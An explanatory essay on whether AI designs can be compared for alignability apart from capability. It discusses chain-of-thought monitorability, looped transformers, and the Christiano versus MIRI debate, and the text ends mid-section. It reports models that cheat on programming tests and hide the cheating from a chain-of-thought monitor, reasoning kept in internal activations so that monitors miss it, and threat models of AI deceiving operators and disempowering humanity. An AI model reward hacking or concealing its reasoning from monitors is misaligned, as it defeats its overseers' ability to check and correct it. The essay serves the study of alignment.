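# Whether an AI architecture's alignability can be assessed apart from its capability

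## What alignability means and what must be held fixed to compare designs

The alignability of an AI design is how easily people can use available methods to make systems of that design pursue the intended goals, and to check that they do. Some researchers think that certain designs are much easier to align than others, and that the easy ones need not be the most powerful. If so, a developer could compare designs on alignability as well as capability before choosing which to build. But alignability may not be a separate property to compare, because an alignable design might simply be a good design, or alignment might depend entirely on later training.

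The relevant part of a design is its architecture, which is the structure of a model's computation when it runs, including any loops and the way its outputs feed back in. Architecture excludes the training data and the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Capability is how well a system performs tasks. Researchers measure it with benchmark scores or, for language models, with pretraining loss (lower is better), which is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text.

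### Alignment, competence and the alignment tax

The meaning of "alignment" is less settled. In the talk *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what people want, and treats competence as a separate matter. By this definition, an assistant that tries to book the right flight but books the wrong one is aligned but incompetent. An assistant that books flawlessly, but always with the airline that pays its maker a commission, is competent but misaligned.

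Asking whether alignability can be assessed apart from capability only makes sense if alignment concerns which goals a system pursues and capability concerns how well it pursues them. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a common usage without this distinction, in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Aligning a system would then mean making it better at tasks, so alignability and capability would be the same by definition and could not be assessed separately.

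Alignment in this sense is a property of a trained system, not of an architecture alone. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most modern alignment techniques work by shaping the training data. An architecture does not specify that data and can only make a system easier or harder to align.

Aligning a system usually takes extra time or computing power, or makes the system perform worse. This burden, measured against an unaligned system, is called the alignment tax. It ranges from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to the point where aligning the system destroys everything that made it useful. Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's diagram *AI alignment landscape* (2019), noted that the tax applies to alignment and not to competence, so money spent on making a system more skilful does not count. Other things equal, a more alignable design is one with a lower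 tax. Researchers could lower the tax by designing algorithms that are easier to align or by finding ways to align the algorithms that already work. Christiano and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, disagree about which to pursue.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, so most of the evidence on alignability concerns them. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step moves information between positions, so that the list for "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" refers to. A simple network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding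 AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, stress that each step adds its result to the list and leaves the earlier contents in place. Leaving out some rescaling:

numbers after a layer = numbers before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, each position holds its original numbers plus everything that the layers added. The model turns the final numbers at the last position into a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

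All of these internal numbers are open to inspection, at least for whoever runs the model. The trouble is that they come without labels, and a single unit in the network often responds to several things that have nothing to do with one another. Researchers who try to make sense of them often look for a task circuit, the small part of a network that carries out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. (Complexity theorists also study "circuits", Boolean and arithmetic ones. Those are something else.)

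A chain of thought, the text in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, is much easier to read. In a transformer, information only moves up the layers during a single pass, so a result that first appears in layer 40 can reach layer 5 only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it back as input. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude from this, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps in a transformer must pass through the written text at some point. People can usually follow the text because the model learned to write by imitating people and still mostly uses words in their ordinary senses. For example, models that exploit flaws in a test often write something like "Let's hack" first.

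Korbak and colleagues note limits to this argument. On hard tasks a model needs the text as working memory, but on easier ones it only tends to write its reasoning down, and changes in training could remove that tendency. Even on hard tasks, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, and the incriminating part may be left out.

A different architecture can also remove the need for a model to write its reasoning down. Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numbers without writing it down. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, can do more of it by passing its internal state through the same layers several times before producing any text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a way to measure the capacity for such reasoning. Opaque serial depth is the longest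 chain of computation steps a system can perform without passing through a state that people can read. It grows with the number of layers in a standard transformer, and loops can increase it much further.

### What researchers measure instead

Nobody can measure alignability directly. That would require building many systems of each design, trying to align them all, and then finding out which attempts had worked. The last step is unsolved, so researchers use measurable proxies such as interpretability, steerability and monitorability. Interpretability is how far people can work out from a model's internals what it computes and why. Steerability is how reliably they can change its behaviour as intended without other damage. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell relevant facts about the model's behaviour from its reasoning, actions or internal activity. Steerability bears on making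 a system pursue the right goals, while interpretability and monitorability bear on checking whether it does.

A system can score well on any of them, including steerability, and still be misaligned. Barez and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that gives in whenever a patient disagrees with it. Engineers record the chatbot's internal numbers on examples of standing firm and of giving in, average the difference, and add it back in while the chatbot writes. The fix often weakens on tasks that differ a little from the examples, and there is no warning when it stops working. Anyone who can steer a model away from flattery can also steer it towards harm, so the behaviour of a very steerable model depends on who is steering it.

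Interpretability is limited in a different way, because knowing exactly how a model refuses a request does not settle which requests it should refuse. That knowledge is also nearly always partial. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no circuit for deception after examining 30% of a model's computations, when the circuit could be in the other 70%.

A model that writes "Let's hack" and then hacks is easy to monitor but clearly misaligned. If a model can do its harmful reasoning in its internal activations, its written text can look harmless. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for monitoring a model's written reasoning to work. The text must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning; it must be in readable language; it must reflect the computation the model performed; the monitor must catch harmful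 behaviour in it; and reading it must reveal more than watching the model's actions alone. Architecture most directly affects whether the text is necessary, while the other conditions depend heavily on training and on the monitor.

A formal model makes the distance between being aligned and being understood easier to see. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), an AI system left to itself takes the action θ + b, where θ is the right action and b is the system's bias. The paper measures alignment by the average bias and interpretability by how uncertain people are about the bias, a narrower sense of the word than the one above. If harm grows with the square of the error, then

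expected harm = (average bias)² + variance of the bias.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one system has a known bias of exactly 1. Its expected harm, the square of its average bias plus the variance, is 1. Another system has a 3/4 chance of no bias and a 1/4 chance of a bias of 2. Its average bias is only 0.5, but the variance is 0.75, so its expected harm is also 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. Better understanding of a system can make up for worse alignment in this sum, but the two are separate terms.

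The proxies also have practical weaknesses. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls measuring monitorability efficiently an open problem and proposes scoring two aspects of it: whether a reader can follow the text and whether the text contains all the reasoning. Barez and colleagues note that researchers developed most interpretability methods on transformers. So an unfamiliar architecture may score badly because nobody has built tools for it yet. Since alignability depends on the available methods, this is a real disadvantage today, but a few years of tool-building could remove it.

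### Three questions

Alignability may not be a distinct property of designs. It might be the same thing as capability, if better models are always easier to direct and to check, or it might depend so much on training that the architecture hardly matters. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take the second possibility seriously in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They took a small language model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while keeping the cheating out of its chain of thought. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught 1.4% of the cheats. After further training that rewarded text informative about the model's output, the same monitor caught 37.4%, and false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Since monitorability changed this much with the same architecture, it is a poor proxy for comparing the alignability of designs unless their training is also comparable.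 Architecture may still matter, because the same training might have achieved less on a model with less need to write anything down.

A developer would like to measure a system's alignability before paying for a training run, but most proxies need a trained model, and by then its capability is known. One exception is the version of opaque serial depth that Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) define in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. A developer can determine it before training starts, given the architecture, the training recipe and the way the system will run in use. The drawback, which they accept, is that the number stays the same under ordinary later training, even training that makes the chain of thought illegible.

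Researchers can afford to compare designs on small models, but the worry is about large, powerful ones, where the ranking might not hold. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* considers the possibility that bias does not consistently rise or fall as capability grows, so that a very powerful system might be aligned while an intermediate one is quite biased. If such relationships exist and differ between designs, the ranking of two designs could reverse as capability grows.

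The answers to these questions can differ. Alignability could be real but visible only after training. A measure could be easy to compute in advance and rank small models correctly, but fail on large ones. Proposals tend to depend on some of the answers more than others. In *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, Watts and Sokol (2026) want developers to design models for monitoring from the start. This assumes that architecture makes a lasting difference, but not that anyone can measure the difference before training.

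### A worked example with invented numbers

Every figure in this table is invented. "Parts" is the number of components in the task circuit for a typical behaviour, so fewer parts stand for better interpretability.

| Model | Errors | Parts needed to explain a behaviour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 20% | 800 | 1 |
| Design B, cheap version | 30% | 40 | 1 |
| Design B, expensive version | 20% | 50 | 100 |

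At a fixed cost of 1 unit, design B needs 40 parts and design A needs 800, but B makes 50% more errors. This comparison cannot show that B's design is easier to understand, because a weaker model may be simpler inside only because it does less, just as a pocket calculator is easier to explain than a laptop. It does show that anyone with exactly 1 unit to spend has to choose between A's fewer errors and B's fewer parts.

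In a matched-capability comparison, the experimenter tunes two designs to perform equally well, so that a difference in the proxy can't be due to a difference in capability. When both designs make 20% errors, B needs 50 parts against A's 800, and its advantage shrinks from twentyfold to sixteenfold. B's own count rose from 40 to 50 as it improved, so its weaker performance explained a factor of 1.25 of the original gap (20 = 16 × 1.25). On these numbers, B is the more interpretable design even at equal performance, but it needs 100 times as much computing power. The extra 99 units could be called an alignment tax only if having 50 parts to study led to an aligned system, which the table doesn't measure. The ratios are similar to published ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports circuits about 16 times smaller at equal pretraining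 loss, in models that need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power.

Instead of improving B, the experimenter could match the two designs by training A less, until it too makes 30% errors, and then counting its parts. This could give a different answer. If the weakened A still needed 700 parts, the case for B would be stronger. If it needed only 60, most of B's advantage would exist only at the higher level of performance. Each matched pair compares the designs at only one level of capability. A fuller comparison would use each design's capability-interpretability frontier, which is the best interpretability the design can reach at each level of capability. The table gives two points for B and only one for A.

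The table also has no row for A at a cost of 100, where A would presumably have an error rate below 20%. A company with 100 units to spend would therefore give up that better performance if it chose B for being easier to read. This is why a clear win for B at equal capability may not persuade anyone to build it.

The table does not say how many weights each model has, so comparing the designs at equal size requires another invented fact. Suppose first that A and the low-compute B are the same size and the high-compute B is far larger. The equal-size comparison is then between A and the low-compute B, and it gives the same verdict as the equal-compute comparison, with the same confusion. But suppose the high-compute B is no larger than A and used its 100 units of compute to train for longer. Then the equal-size comparison shows two models with 20% errors, A needing 800 parts and B needing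 50, and B appears to be an improvement with no drawback because the comparison leaves out its extra training compute. Size is therefore a poor thing to hold fixed. It can also be ambiguous, because in a network where most of the weights are zero, someone has to decide whether to count the zeros.

None of these comparisons involves a powerful system. Suppose a model is only worth deploying at 2% errors. B went from 30% to 20% at 100 times the cost and with ten more parts, and two points are too few to predict what reaching 2% would take. B might stay sixteen times simpler than A, or its part count might grow faster and overtake A's. Gao and colleagues raise a gloomier possibility, that more capable language models perform complex tasks in ways that defy simple description. Both designs would then need more parts than anyone could follow, so it would hardly matter which needed fewer.

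## The dispute over building alignable designs or aligning the designs that work

If the most capable AI systems are too complicated for anyone to understand, researchers can look for another kind of AI whose reasoning they do understand, or try to align the complicated kind anyway. Alignment researchers argued about this choice years before anyone compared the interpretability of designs at equal performance. MIRI wanted new designs, while Christiano wanted to align whatever designs turned out to work. MIRI's plan makes sense only if some designs are much easier to align than others, so its arguments are a good place to look for reasons to believe this.

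The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who discussed the matter with both sides, describes it as a disagreement over "messy" and "principled" AI. Researchers find messy AI by searching for something that works, usually by gradient descent, in which a program measures a network's errors, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect them, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce them, and repeats this many times. Nobody chooses the reasoning that the finished network uses, whereas in principled AI people would choose it, drawing on theories similar to Bayesian probability theory, which gives rules for changing beliefs as evidence comes in. The contrast is slightly less sharp than the labels imply. Nate Soares, one of the three MIRI researchers whose views Taylor contrasts with Christiano's, thought that an aligned AI with general intelligence would most likely combine ordinary machine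 learning with parts that look nothing like it.

### The case for each plan

The two sides share the same fears but disagree about the engineering. According to Taylor, they agree that a highly intelligent system can have silly goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and that an advanced system would by default gather resources and deceive its operators, since this helps with almost any goal. They also agree that patching one failure usually leads to another. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano begins by agreeing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity.

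People who are confused about something like free will can sometimes resolve the confusion by asking what sort of algorithm in their heads would produce it. MIRI's case begins with the hope of doing the same for intelligence. Its researchers doubted that mainstream AI research would do this, because a system can work well while its makers stay as confused as before. Taylor's example is a neural network that predicts mathematical facts. Mathematicians are often unsure whether an unproved statement is true, and nobody fully understands how they should reason under that kind of uncertainty. The network might guess well, but its designers would have learned nothing about the reasoning, which would be hidden in the weights.

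Taylor's example of doing better is the minimax algorithm for playing games. For each possible move, the program assumes the opponent will give the strongest reply, then it picks the move that leaves it best off. Anyone can see why it chose a move, and a thoughtful person could have chosen the move for the same reason. MIRI wanted something comparable for intelligence in general. If an AI followed an idealised version of human reasoning, people would have an explanation of its actions, and so a reason to trust it. Without such an explanation, it would be hard to justify believing the AI was aligned. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, denies that building on logic and probability would make a system much easier to interpret, but MIRI's plan depended on something like this being true.

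Christiano argues, in part, that safety researchers are such a small share of AI researchers that they are unlikely to invent a better kind of AI than everyone else put together. If they want an aligned AI that can compete, they should therefore use the technology everyone else is using. Christiano also suspected that good reasoning is messy, as biology is. AI researchers have often tried to program an idealised version of how people do a task, and systems that learned the task from data have often outperformed those programs.

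Christiano therefore proposed that when an unaligned system is competent for some reason, researchers should try to build an aligned system that is competent for the same reason, or else find out exactly what stops them. For example, if the system works because gradient descent searches for weights that make it competent, they should try using gradient descent to search for weights that make it both competent and aligned. Christiano thought that almost every technical problem either has a solution or is impossible for a reason people can discover, so alternating between proposed solutions and proofs of impossibility should make progress.

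The method also needs a way to tell whether the AI is behaving well. Christiano argued that people need to check only a small sample of its decisions, and can check those very carefully. If an AI makes one decision per second, an overseer who spends a whole day on a single decision can check one in 86,400, and can use other AI systems to help. Christiano had no proof that so small a sample would be enough, but he knew of no proof that it couldn't be.

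The two sides also disagreed about how much theory an aligned AI requires. MIRI studied questions such as how an ideal agent should decide when other agents can predict its decisions. Christiano thought an AI could help people, in the ordinary sense, with what they currently want without anyone first settling those questions, just as people help one another without a theory of ideal decisions. Taylor found this persuasive but reported MIRI's worry that the same confusions would return as soon as anyone tried to define "help" precisely.

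The two plans match the two ways of lowering the alignment tax in Christiano's 2019 scheme. One is to make an already alignable algorithm more competitive. Christiano's example of such an algorithm was an AI that has readable beliefs about the world and acts on them, as opposed to a black box that somebody optimises from outside. Christiano called the view that the readable kind is easier to align fairly common among academics, and attributed it to MIRI as well. Christiano mostly worked on the other way, which is to align existing algorithms, in particular those that learn. In the previous section's invented table, MIRI would try to make design B more competitive, and Christiano would try to make design A easier to align.

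In Christiano's diagram of this scheme, the type of AI appears only at the fourth level down. Rohin Shah, commenting on the diagram, was unsure whether the levels above that would make as much sense for, say, a very powerful system that works by deduction. If even the division between alignment and competence suits some kinds of AI better than others, the alignment tax for a learning system might not be comparable to the one for a deductive system.

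### How many designs have to be alignable

Taylor was somewhat optimistic about Christiano's plan but saw how it might fail. Finding one good AI system could be far easier than turning arbitrary unaligned systems into aligned ones that can compete with them. In logical terms, Christiano's aim contains a universal quantifier, a hidden "for every":

- MIRI needs there to be at least one powerful design that people can align.
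- Christiano needs people to be able to build, for every powerful design, an aligned version that performs about as well.

A single working example would prove that the kind of design MIRI wants exists, but repeated failures to build one wouldn't prove that it doesn't. Christiano's aim is harder to confirm than to refute, since success on many designs wouldn't prove that the next one can be aligned, and a single design that no possible method could align would show that the aim is unachievable. Taylor thought such a result would be useful because it would show researchers which part of the goal to relax. Taylor also thought it might persuade developers that they had to coordinate, since an aligned AI couldn't compete on its own.

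Christiano's own aim was more modest than "for every" suggests. In a discussion with the cryptographer Wei Dai, Christiano asked for a recipe that takes the products of a research programme, such as its hardware, type of model and training algorithms, and turns them into a benign AI that can compete with whatever the programme would otherwise have produced. Christiano suspected that such recipes exist for some research programmes and not for others, and wanted people to treat those without one with care. Christiano therefore agreed with MIRI that designs differ in alignability. They disagreed about how much of the difference clever methods could remove, and whether the most capable designs would be among the hopeless ones.

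Christiano expected alignment to require extra work, but hoped that this work would grow more slowly than the research programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme of 100 researcher-years needs 10 more for alignment, an alignment tax of 10%. If the extra work grows in proportion to the programme, a programme of 10,000 researcher-years needs 1,000 more and the tax stays at 10%. If it grows with the square root of the programme's size, the larger programme needs only 100 more and the tax falls to 1%. Christiano leaned towards slower growth but admitted that the argument was far from settled. It seemed plausible that running an aligned system could cost an extra 1,000%, or an extra 0.1%. Researchers have since measured alignment taxes on particular models, but nobody in this discussion had a figure.

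Christiano also described a case that he thought might refute the plan. A translation program learns to predict how highly a person would rate a translation, then searches for the translation with the highest predicted rating. The search is useful, but it may find text that exploits flaws in the person's predicted judgment instead of text that translates well. Christiano did not know how to get the benefit of the search without that risk.

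Wei Dai was more pessimistic than either side and thought that aligning an AI to complex human values would probably put it at a disadvantage. An aligned AI would be more complex than an unaligned one, and therefore harder to design, code, maintain and secure. An AI with a human controller at its core, or an elaborate procedure for working out what people value, gives an attacker much more to target than a paperclip maximiser, whose core can be simple. Its developers would also have to preserve its alignment every time they improved it.

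This comparison suits an AI with an explicitly programmed goal better than it suits today's language models, whose developers don't write a simple goal into even the unaligned version. The point about improvements still applies, because each new model needs its own alignment training and tests.

Dai thought that efficient aligned systems almost certainly exist somewhere among all possible minds, and so doubted that anyone would find the neat proof of impossibility that Taylor and Christiano hoped for. Dai's objection was that aligned systems would take more time and money to build, for many messy reasons. This is a problem for MIRI's plan as well, because an alignable design could exist but be too expensive for anyone to find.

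Dai also asked what would happen if Christiano had a recipe for research programme A and another for programme B, and someone combined the products of both into a more powerful AI for which no recipe exists. Christiano proposed handling A, then B, then the combination, prioritising the combinations that people seemed likely to deploy. This is a problem for scoring each architecture's alignability, because a component's score might not carry over to the systems that contain it.

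Quintin Pope, another critic of MIRI's pessimism, observes in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that capability improvements have usually worked well with existing alignment methods, and he expects this to continue. That would favour Christiano's plan, since alignment work on today's designs would stay useful as designs improve. But Pope is extrapolating from past improvements, and a change in architecture can break the pattern. For example, a looped transformer that no longer needed to write out its reasoning would be more capable in some ways, but a monitor that reads the chain of thought would no longer work on it.

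### MIRI's attempt to build the alternative

MIRI tried to carry out its plan through a research programme it began in 2017. It described the programme in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (MIRI, 2018) but kept the technical details secret. The programme grew out of ideas by Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Its most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent with new low-level foundations for optimisation, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". MIRI wanted a method that people could apply as broadly as gradient descent, but it did not try to match machine learning on computational efficiency, speed of development or ease of deployment.

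The researchers also looked for parts of thinking that people could understand as thinking, without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI. They built software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell. They often reasoned about this software using type theory, a branch of logic that deals with the kinds of input and output a program can have.

MIRI thought this necessary because it expected any general AI built on principles like those used in 2018 to be too opaque to align in practice, even if existing systems became much more robust. It also thought that developers could reach general AI through enough trial and error without understanding it, just as evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Good performance would therefore not show that anyone had become less confused.

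MIRI openly acknowledged that its more alignable algorithms would not be able to tell pictures of cats from other pictures any time soon, a task that ordinary neural networks had done well for years. For the time being, people would have to judge the research mostly by abstract argument, with few demonstrations to support it. No one could have run a matched-capability comparison between these algorithms and a neural network, because the algorithms had hardly any capability.

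Two years later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky, its leading advocates, no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Progress had been too slow given how soon they feared general AI might arrive. Soares could not say whether MIRI had carried out the plan badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff still had hope for the theory, and a few kept trying to rescue the project.

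Each of Soares's explanations has a different consequence for alignability. If MIRI carried out the plan badly, the failure is not evidence about designs. If the subject is too hard, alignable designs may exist but take a great deal of work to find, and developers should count that work as part of the alignment tax. If the theory was wrong, designs of the kind MIRI had in mind may not exist. Since MIRI kept most of the work private, outsiders have little evidence for choosing between these explanations. The effort was also small, as MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020 on all its activities, including moving its staff during the pandemic.

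A small group's failure to find something in a few years is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Simple improvements can go unnoticed for a long time, as Yudkowsky has illustrated with an example from machine learning. Each unit in a neural network applies a function to its input. For decades, most networks used sigmoids, S-shaped curves that transmit the training signal badly through many layers. The function max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, is simpler and works much better. Yudkowsky used the example to argue that humanity will have to align its first dangerous AI before it has found the simple methods that work, but it is also a reason not to read too much into MIRI's failure.

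The failure is better evidence of how hard it is to build an alignable design. MIRI gave up on competitive performance from the start and put its most senior researchers on the problem, but after about three years they no longer thought it was the best use of their time. Nobody has produced an alignable design from this branch of Christiano's scheme, so developers cannot simply choose one. The failure doesn't vindicate Christiano's own branch, aligning the designs that work, either. MIRI's leaders said that losing hope in their own project had not made them less pessimistic about other people's.

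Research on alignability can also advance capability. MIRI tried to make sure that an earlier result about reasoning under mathematical uncertainty wasn't dangerous before releasing it, and it kept the new programme private partly because the work might help others build more capable AI. Soares later argued that most research that helps people point an AI at a goal probably also helps them build more capable AI, and that a real science of artificial minds would probably make AI more powerful well before it solved alignment. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* says that ontology identification, the problem of finding which parts of an AI's picture of the world correspond to the things people care about, makes alignment difficult and, to some extent, makes capable AI difficult to build as well. Progress on it could therefore improve both alignability and capability, though this does not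 make them the same property. The same advance could make one design much more alignable and another only slightly more so.

### Natural selection, dogs and tigers

MIRI distrusts gradient descent partly because neural networks are hard to read, and partly because a developer could train an AI to do one thing and get an AI that aims at another. MIRI compared training to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but it produced people who care about ice cream and video games and who use birth control. Their goals had gone along with genetic success only in the environment where they evolved.

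Yudkowsky and Soares made this comparison central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training would give a very powerful AI strange goals, that such an AI could take control of the world, and that what it then did would be close to worthless by human standards. They conclude that alignment by gradient descent is hopeless. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith criticises one of the book's central arguments. He has proposed instead that people should control both the motivations and the options of AI systems well enough to use their labour safely.

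The comparison with evolution is about training, not architecture as defined here. It applies equally to standard and looped transformers, because gradient descent sets the weights of both. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, developers would gain little by switching neural architectures and would need a completely different way of making AI. If they are wrong, some neural architectures may still be more alignable than others, but the comparison doesn't help identify which.

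Christiano had already answered the comparison between natural selection and training in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He argued that the analogy is weak because people can shape training deliberately, and that animal breeding would be a better one. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

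Dog breeding is the obvious precedent. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Breeders achieved this by choosing where the animals lived and which of them had puppies. AI developers have finer control, since they choose the training examples and decide what to reward, and gradient descent adjusts every weight while a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation. But dogs show only what breeding does to animals less intelligent than their breeders, and a superintelligent dog might replace its owners with better ones even if it loved them.

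Some researchers also use evolution to predict the speed of AI progress. Human abilities advanced rapidly once people could learn far faster than their genes changed, and these researchers expect a similar jump inside an AI during training. A sudden jump would matter for alignability because developers would have little time to notice that a method that worked on weaker systems had stopped working. Pope replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump happened for reasons specific to evolution.

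A MIRI staff member, speaking personally, answered the breeding analogy with the example of tigers. Tigers hunt by stealth but are bright orange, because selection favored tigers that were hard for their prey to see, and their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection acts only on traits that affect the outcome, and other traits, such as how tigers look to people, can turn out any way. Even breeders who start from a familiar animal get surprises, such as the breathing problems of pugs and bulldogs. AI developers start from something much less familiar, and they don't know which traits their tests fail to check.

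One critic replied that this makes the unchecked traits sound too random. Evidence suggests that gradient descent tends to find simple functions that fit the training data, although a network could represent a vast number of complicated ones that fit equally well. A model that passes its tests is therefore not a random draw from all the models that could pass. The question is then whether the simple functions that fit are the ones the developers wanted, which depends heavily on how well they chose the data. The MIRI staff member accepted that the bias toward simplicity is real but doubted that it is strong enough to remove the problem.

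The tiger example shows a way architecture could matter that the comparison with evolution left out. Developers can select only for what they can observe, so an architecture that lets them see more of a model's computation also lets them look for bad traits that tests of its behaviour would miss. Someone content to keep using gradient descent can accept this reason for preferring interpretable designs. But as the example also shows, if developers train against every bad trait they can see, only the ones they can't see will remain, and the model will seem to have fewer bad traits than it does.

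### Settling such questions without a system to test

Researchers can sometimes establish a firm limit by argument alone, without building anything. Taylor gives an example that fits Christiano's way of looking for obstructions. Suppose a developer trains a model on one kind of input and uses it on another, and a program can distinguish the two kinds. Whatever the architecture, the developer can't tell from the training data which models will keep working, because two models that agree on all the training inputs can disagree completely on the new ones.

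The limit applies to people who can see only a model's answers. Someone who could read its reasoning would have more evidence about how it would handle new inputs. This argument therefore explains why interpretability would be worth some sacrifice, but it does not show that any particular architecture provides it.

Analogies establish only that an outcome is possible. Human evolution shows that a selection process can produce minds with goals of their own, and dogs show that deliberate selection can produce a friendly animal. Neither gives the probability of such an outcome for a transformer, let alone the difference in probability between two kinds of transformer. To rank designs, a developer needs to know how much harder one is to align than another, and in this dispute the estimates of the cost of alignment differed by a factor of 10,000.

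AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019) reports that many of the disagreements between Christiano and MIRI were still messy and that nobody had made them precise. One participant in the discussion of Taylor's account called "messy or principled" a false choice, arguing that what matters is what people can prove about an algorithm, however untidy it looks. A theorist could use that standard to compare two designs before anyone built them. But no one had a definition of alignment exact enough for such a proof about systems as powerful as the ones both sides had in mind.

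Critics of MIRI have drawn a different lesson from the history of flight. When the Wright brothers began to doubt the published aerodynamic data in 1901, they built a wind tunnel and tested more than two hundred wing shapes. Their next glider, with a movable rudder to correct its turns, was the first aircraft that a pilot could control in all three directions of rotation. By the end of 1902, they had made over a thousand glides and largely solved the problem of control, before they fitted an engine. Experiments on small models could similarly show which AI designs are easier to align, if the differences between designs persist in much more powerful systems. MIRI's researchers, however, expected some of the worst problems to appear only in systems capable enough to reason about the real world.

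## Arguments that architecture decides little about alignment

MIRI's plan depended on some designs being much easier to align than others. Several researchers who take the problem just as seriously think architecture has little to do with alignment. They could mean that designs hardly differ in alignability, or that designs differ but nobody can tell how by looking at them. The distinction matters to developers because in the second case it would still be worth training two designs and measuring the difference.

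### Labels and what they refer to

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth argues that systems built from logic or probability seem easier to interpret than neural networks mostly because their parts have names, while a neural network's numbers are unlabelled. His example is a small probabilistic network in which the season affects how often it rains and how often someone runs the sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram is easy to follow, but the program doesn't use the meanings of its labels. If someone replaced "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings, every calculation would come out the same, but a reader would have no idea what the network was about.

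A label can also become false while the network still predicts accurately. Suppose the sprinkler is broken for 100 days, and the network has a sensor on the pavement but no rain gauge. An engineer correctly sets the chance of "rain" at 20% and lets the network keep learning from the sensor. It rains on 20 days, and a street-cleaning lorry wets the pavement on another 20. The network has no variable for lorries, so learning raises the chance of "rain" to 40%. The network now predicts exactly how often the pavement is wet, but its "rain" variable means "something other than the sprinkler wetted the pavement". A gardener who waters the lawn only when the network infers no rain will skip 40 days, and on 20 of them the lawn will get no water.

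A rain gauge would expose the error, but researchers can check a neural network in the same way, for instance by testing whether a unit that seems to detect trees responds to all trees and to nothing else. Wentworth takes interpretability to be this matching of internal parts to things in the world, and he thinks people are no better at it for a node labelled "tree" than for a neuron. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had questioned the common assertion that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not.

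Wentworth's critics replied that people can learn a lot about a system without knowing what its parts refer to. Even if the variables are labeled with random strings, an engineer can see which ones depend on which, and knows that the program combines them by the rules of probability. One critic pointed out that if researchers discovered that a neural network was doing Bayesian inference on some enormous diagram, they would count it as a huge advance, even if nobody could read the diagram. Someone who builds the diagram directly already has that knowledge. Wentworth called this a decent argument and partly accepted it.

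How much this helps depends on the size of the system. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought his title too strong. If a probabilistic program needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can interpret either, even though the ratio is the same.

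Another critic gave game engines and epidemic simulators as examples of large symbolic models that people understand. But people wrote those by hand, and a symbolic system that matched neural networks at everything they do would have to learn most of its own structure. Wentworth added that even in hand-written software, variables can come to represent something other than what their names say, which causes many ordinary bugs. He thought this problem was much worse in a system of the same size that generates its own structure.

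These arguments don't show that all designs are equally alignable. Wentworth conceded that a probabilistic model could be more interpretable than a neural network for the same system, though he thought the central problem was the same for both. His argument is a reason not to judge a design by its appearance. Measuring how large the advantage is would require training both kinds of system to the same performance and testing how well the parts of each correspond to things in the world. Nobody in the discussion had done this at scale.

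### Advising and manipulating

Byrnes made a stronger claim in an exchange with Johannes Mayer. Like MIRI, Mayer hopes to design the algorithms of intelligence by hand instead of finding them by gradient descent. His project focuses on how a system builds a world-model, its internal picture of how the world works. Ideally, people would understand every part of the algorithm that builds the world-model, even if the world-model itself were too large to read.

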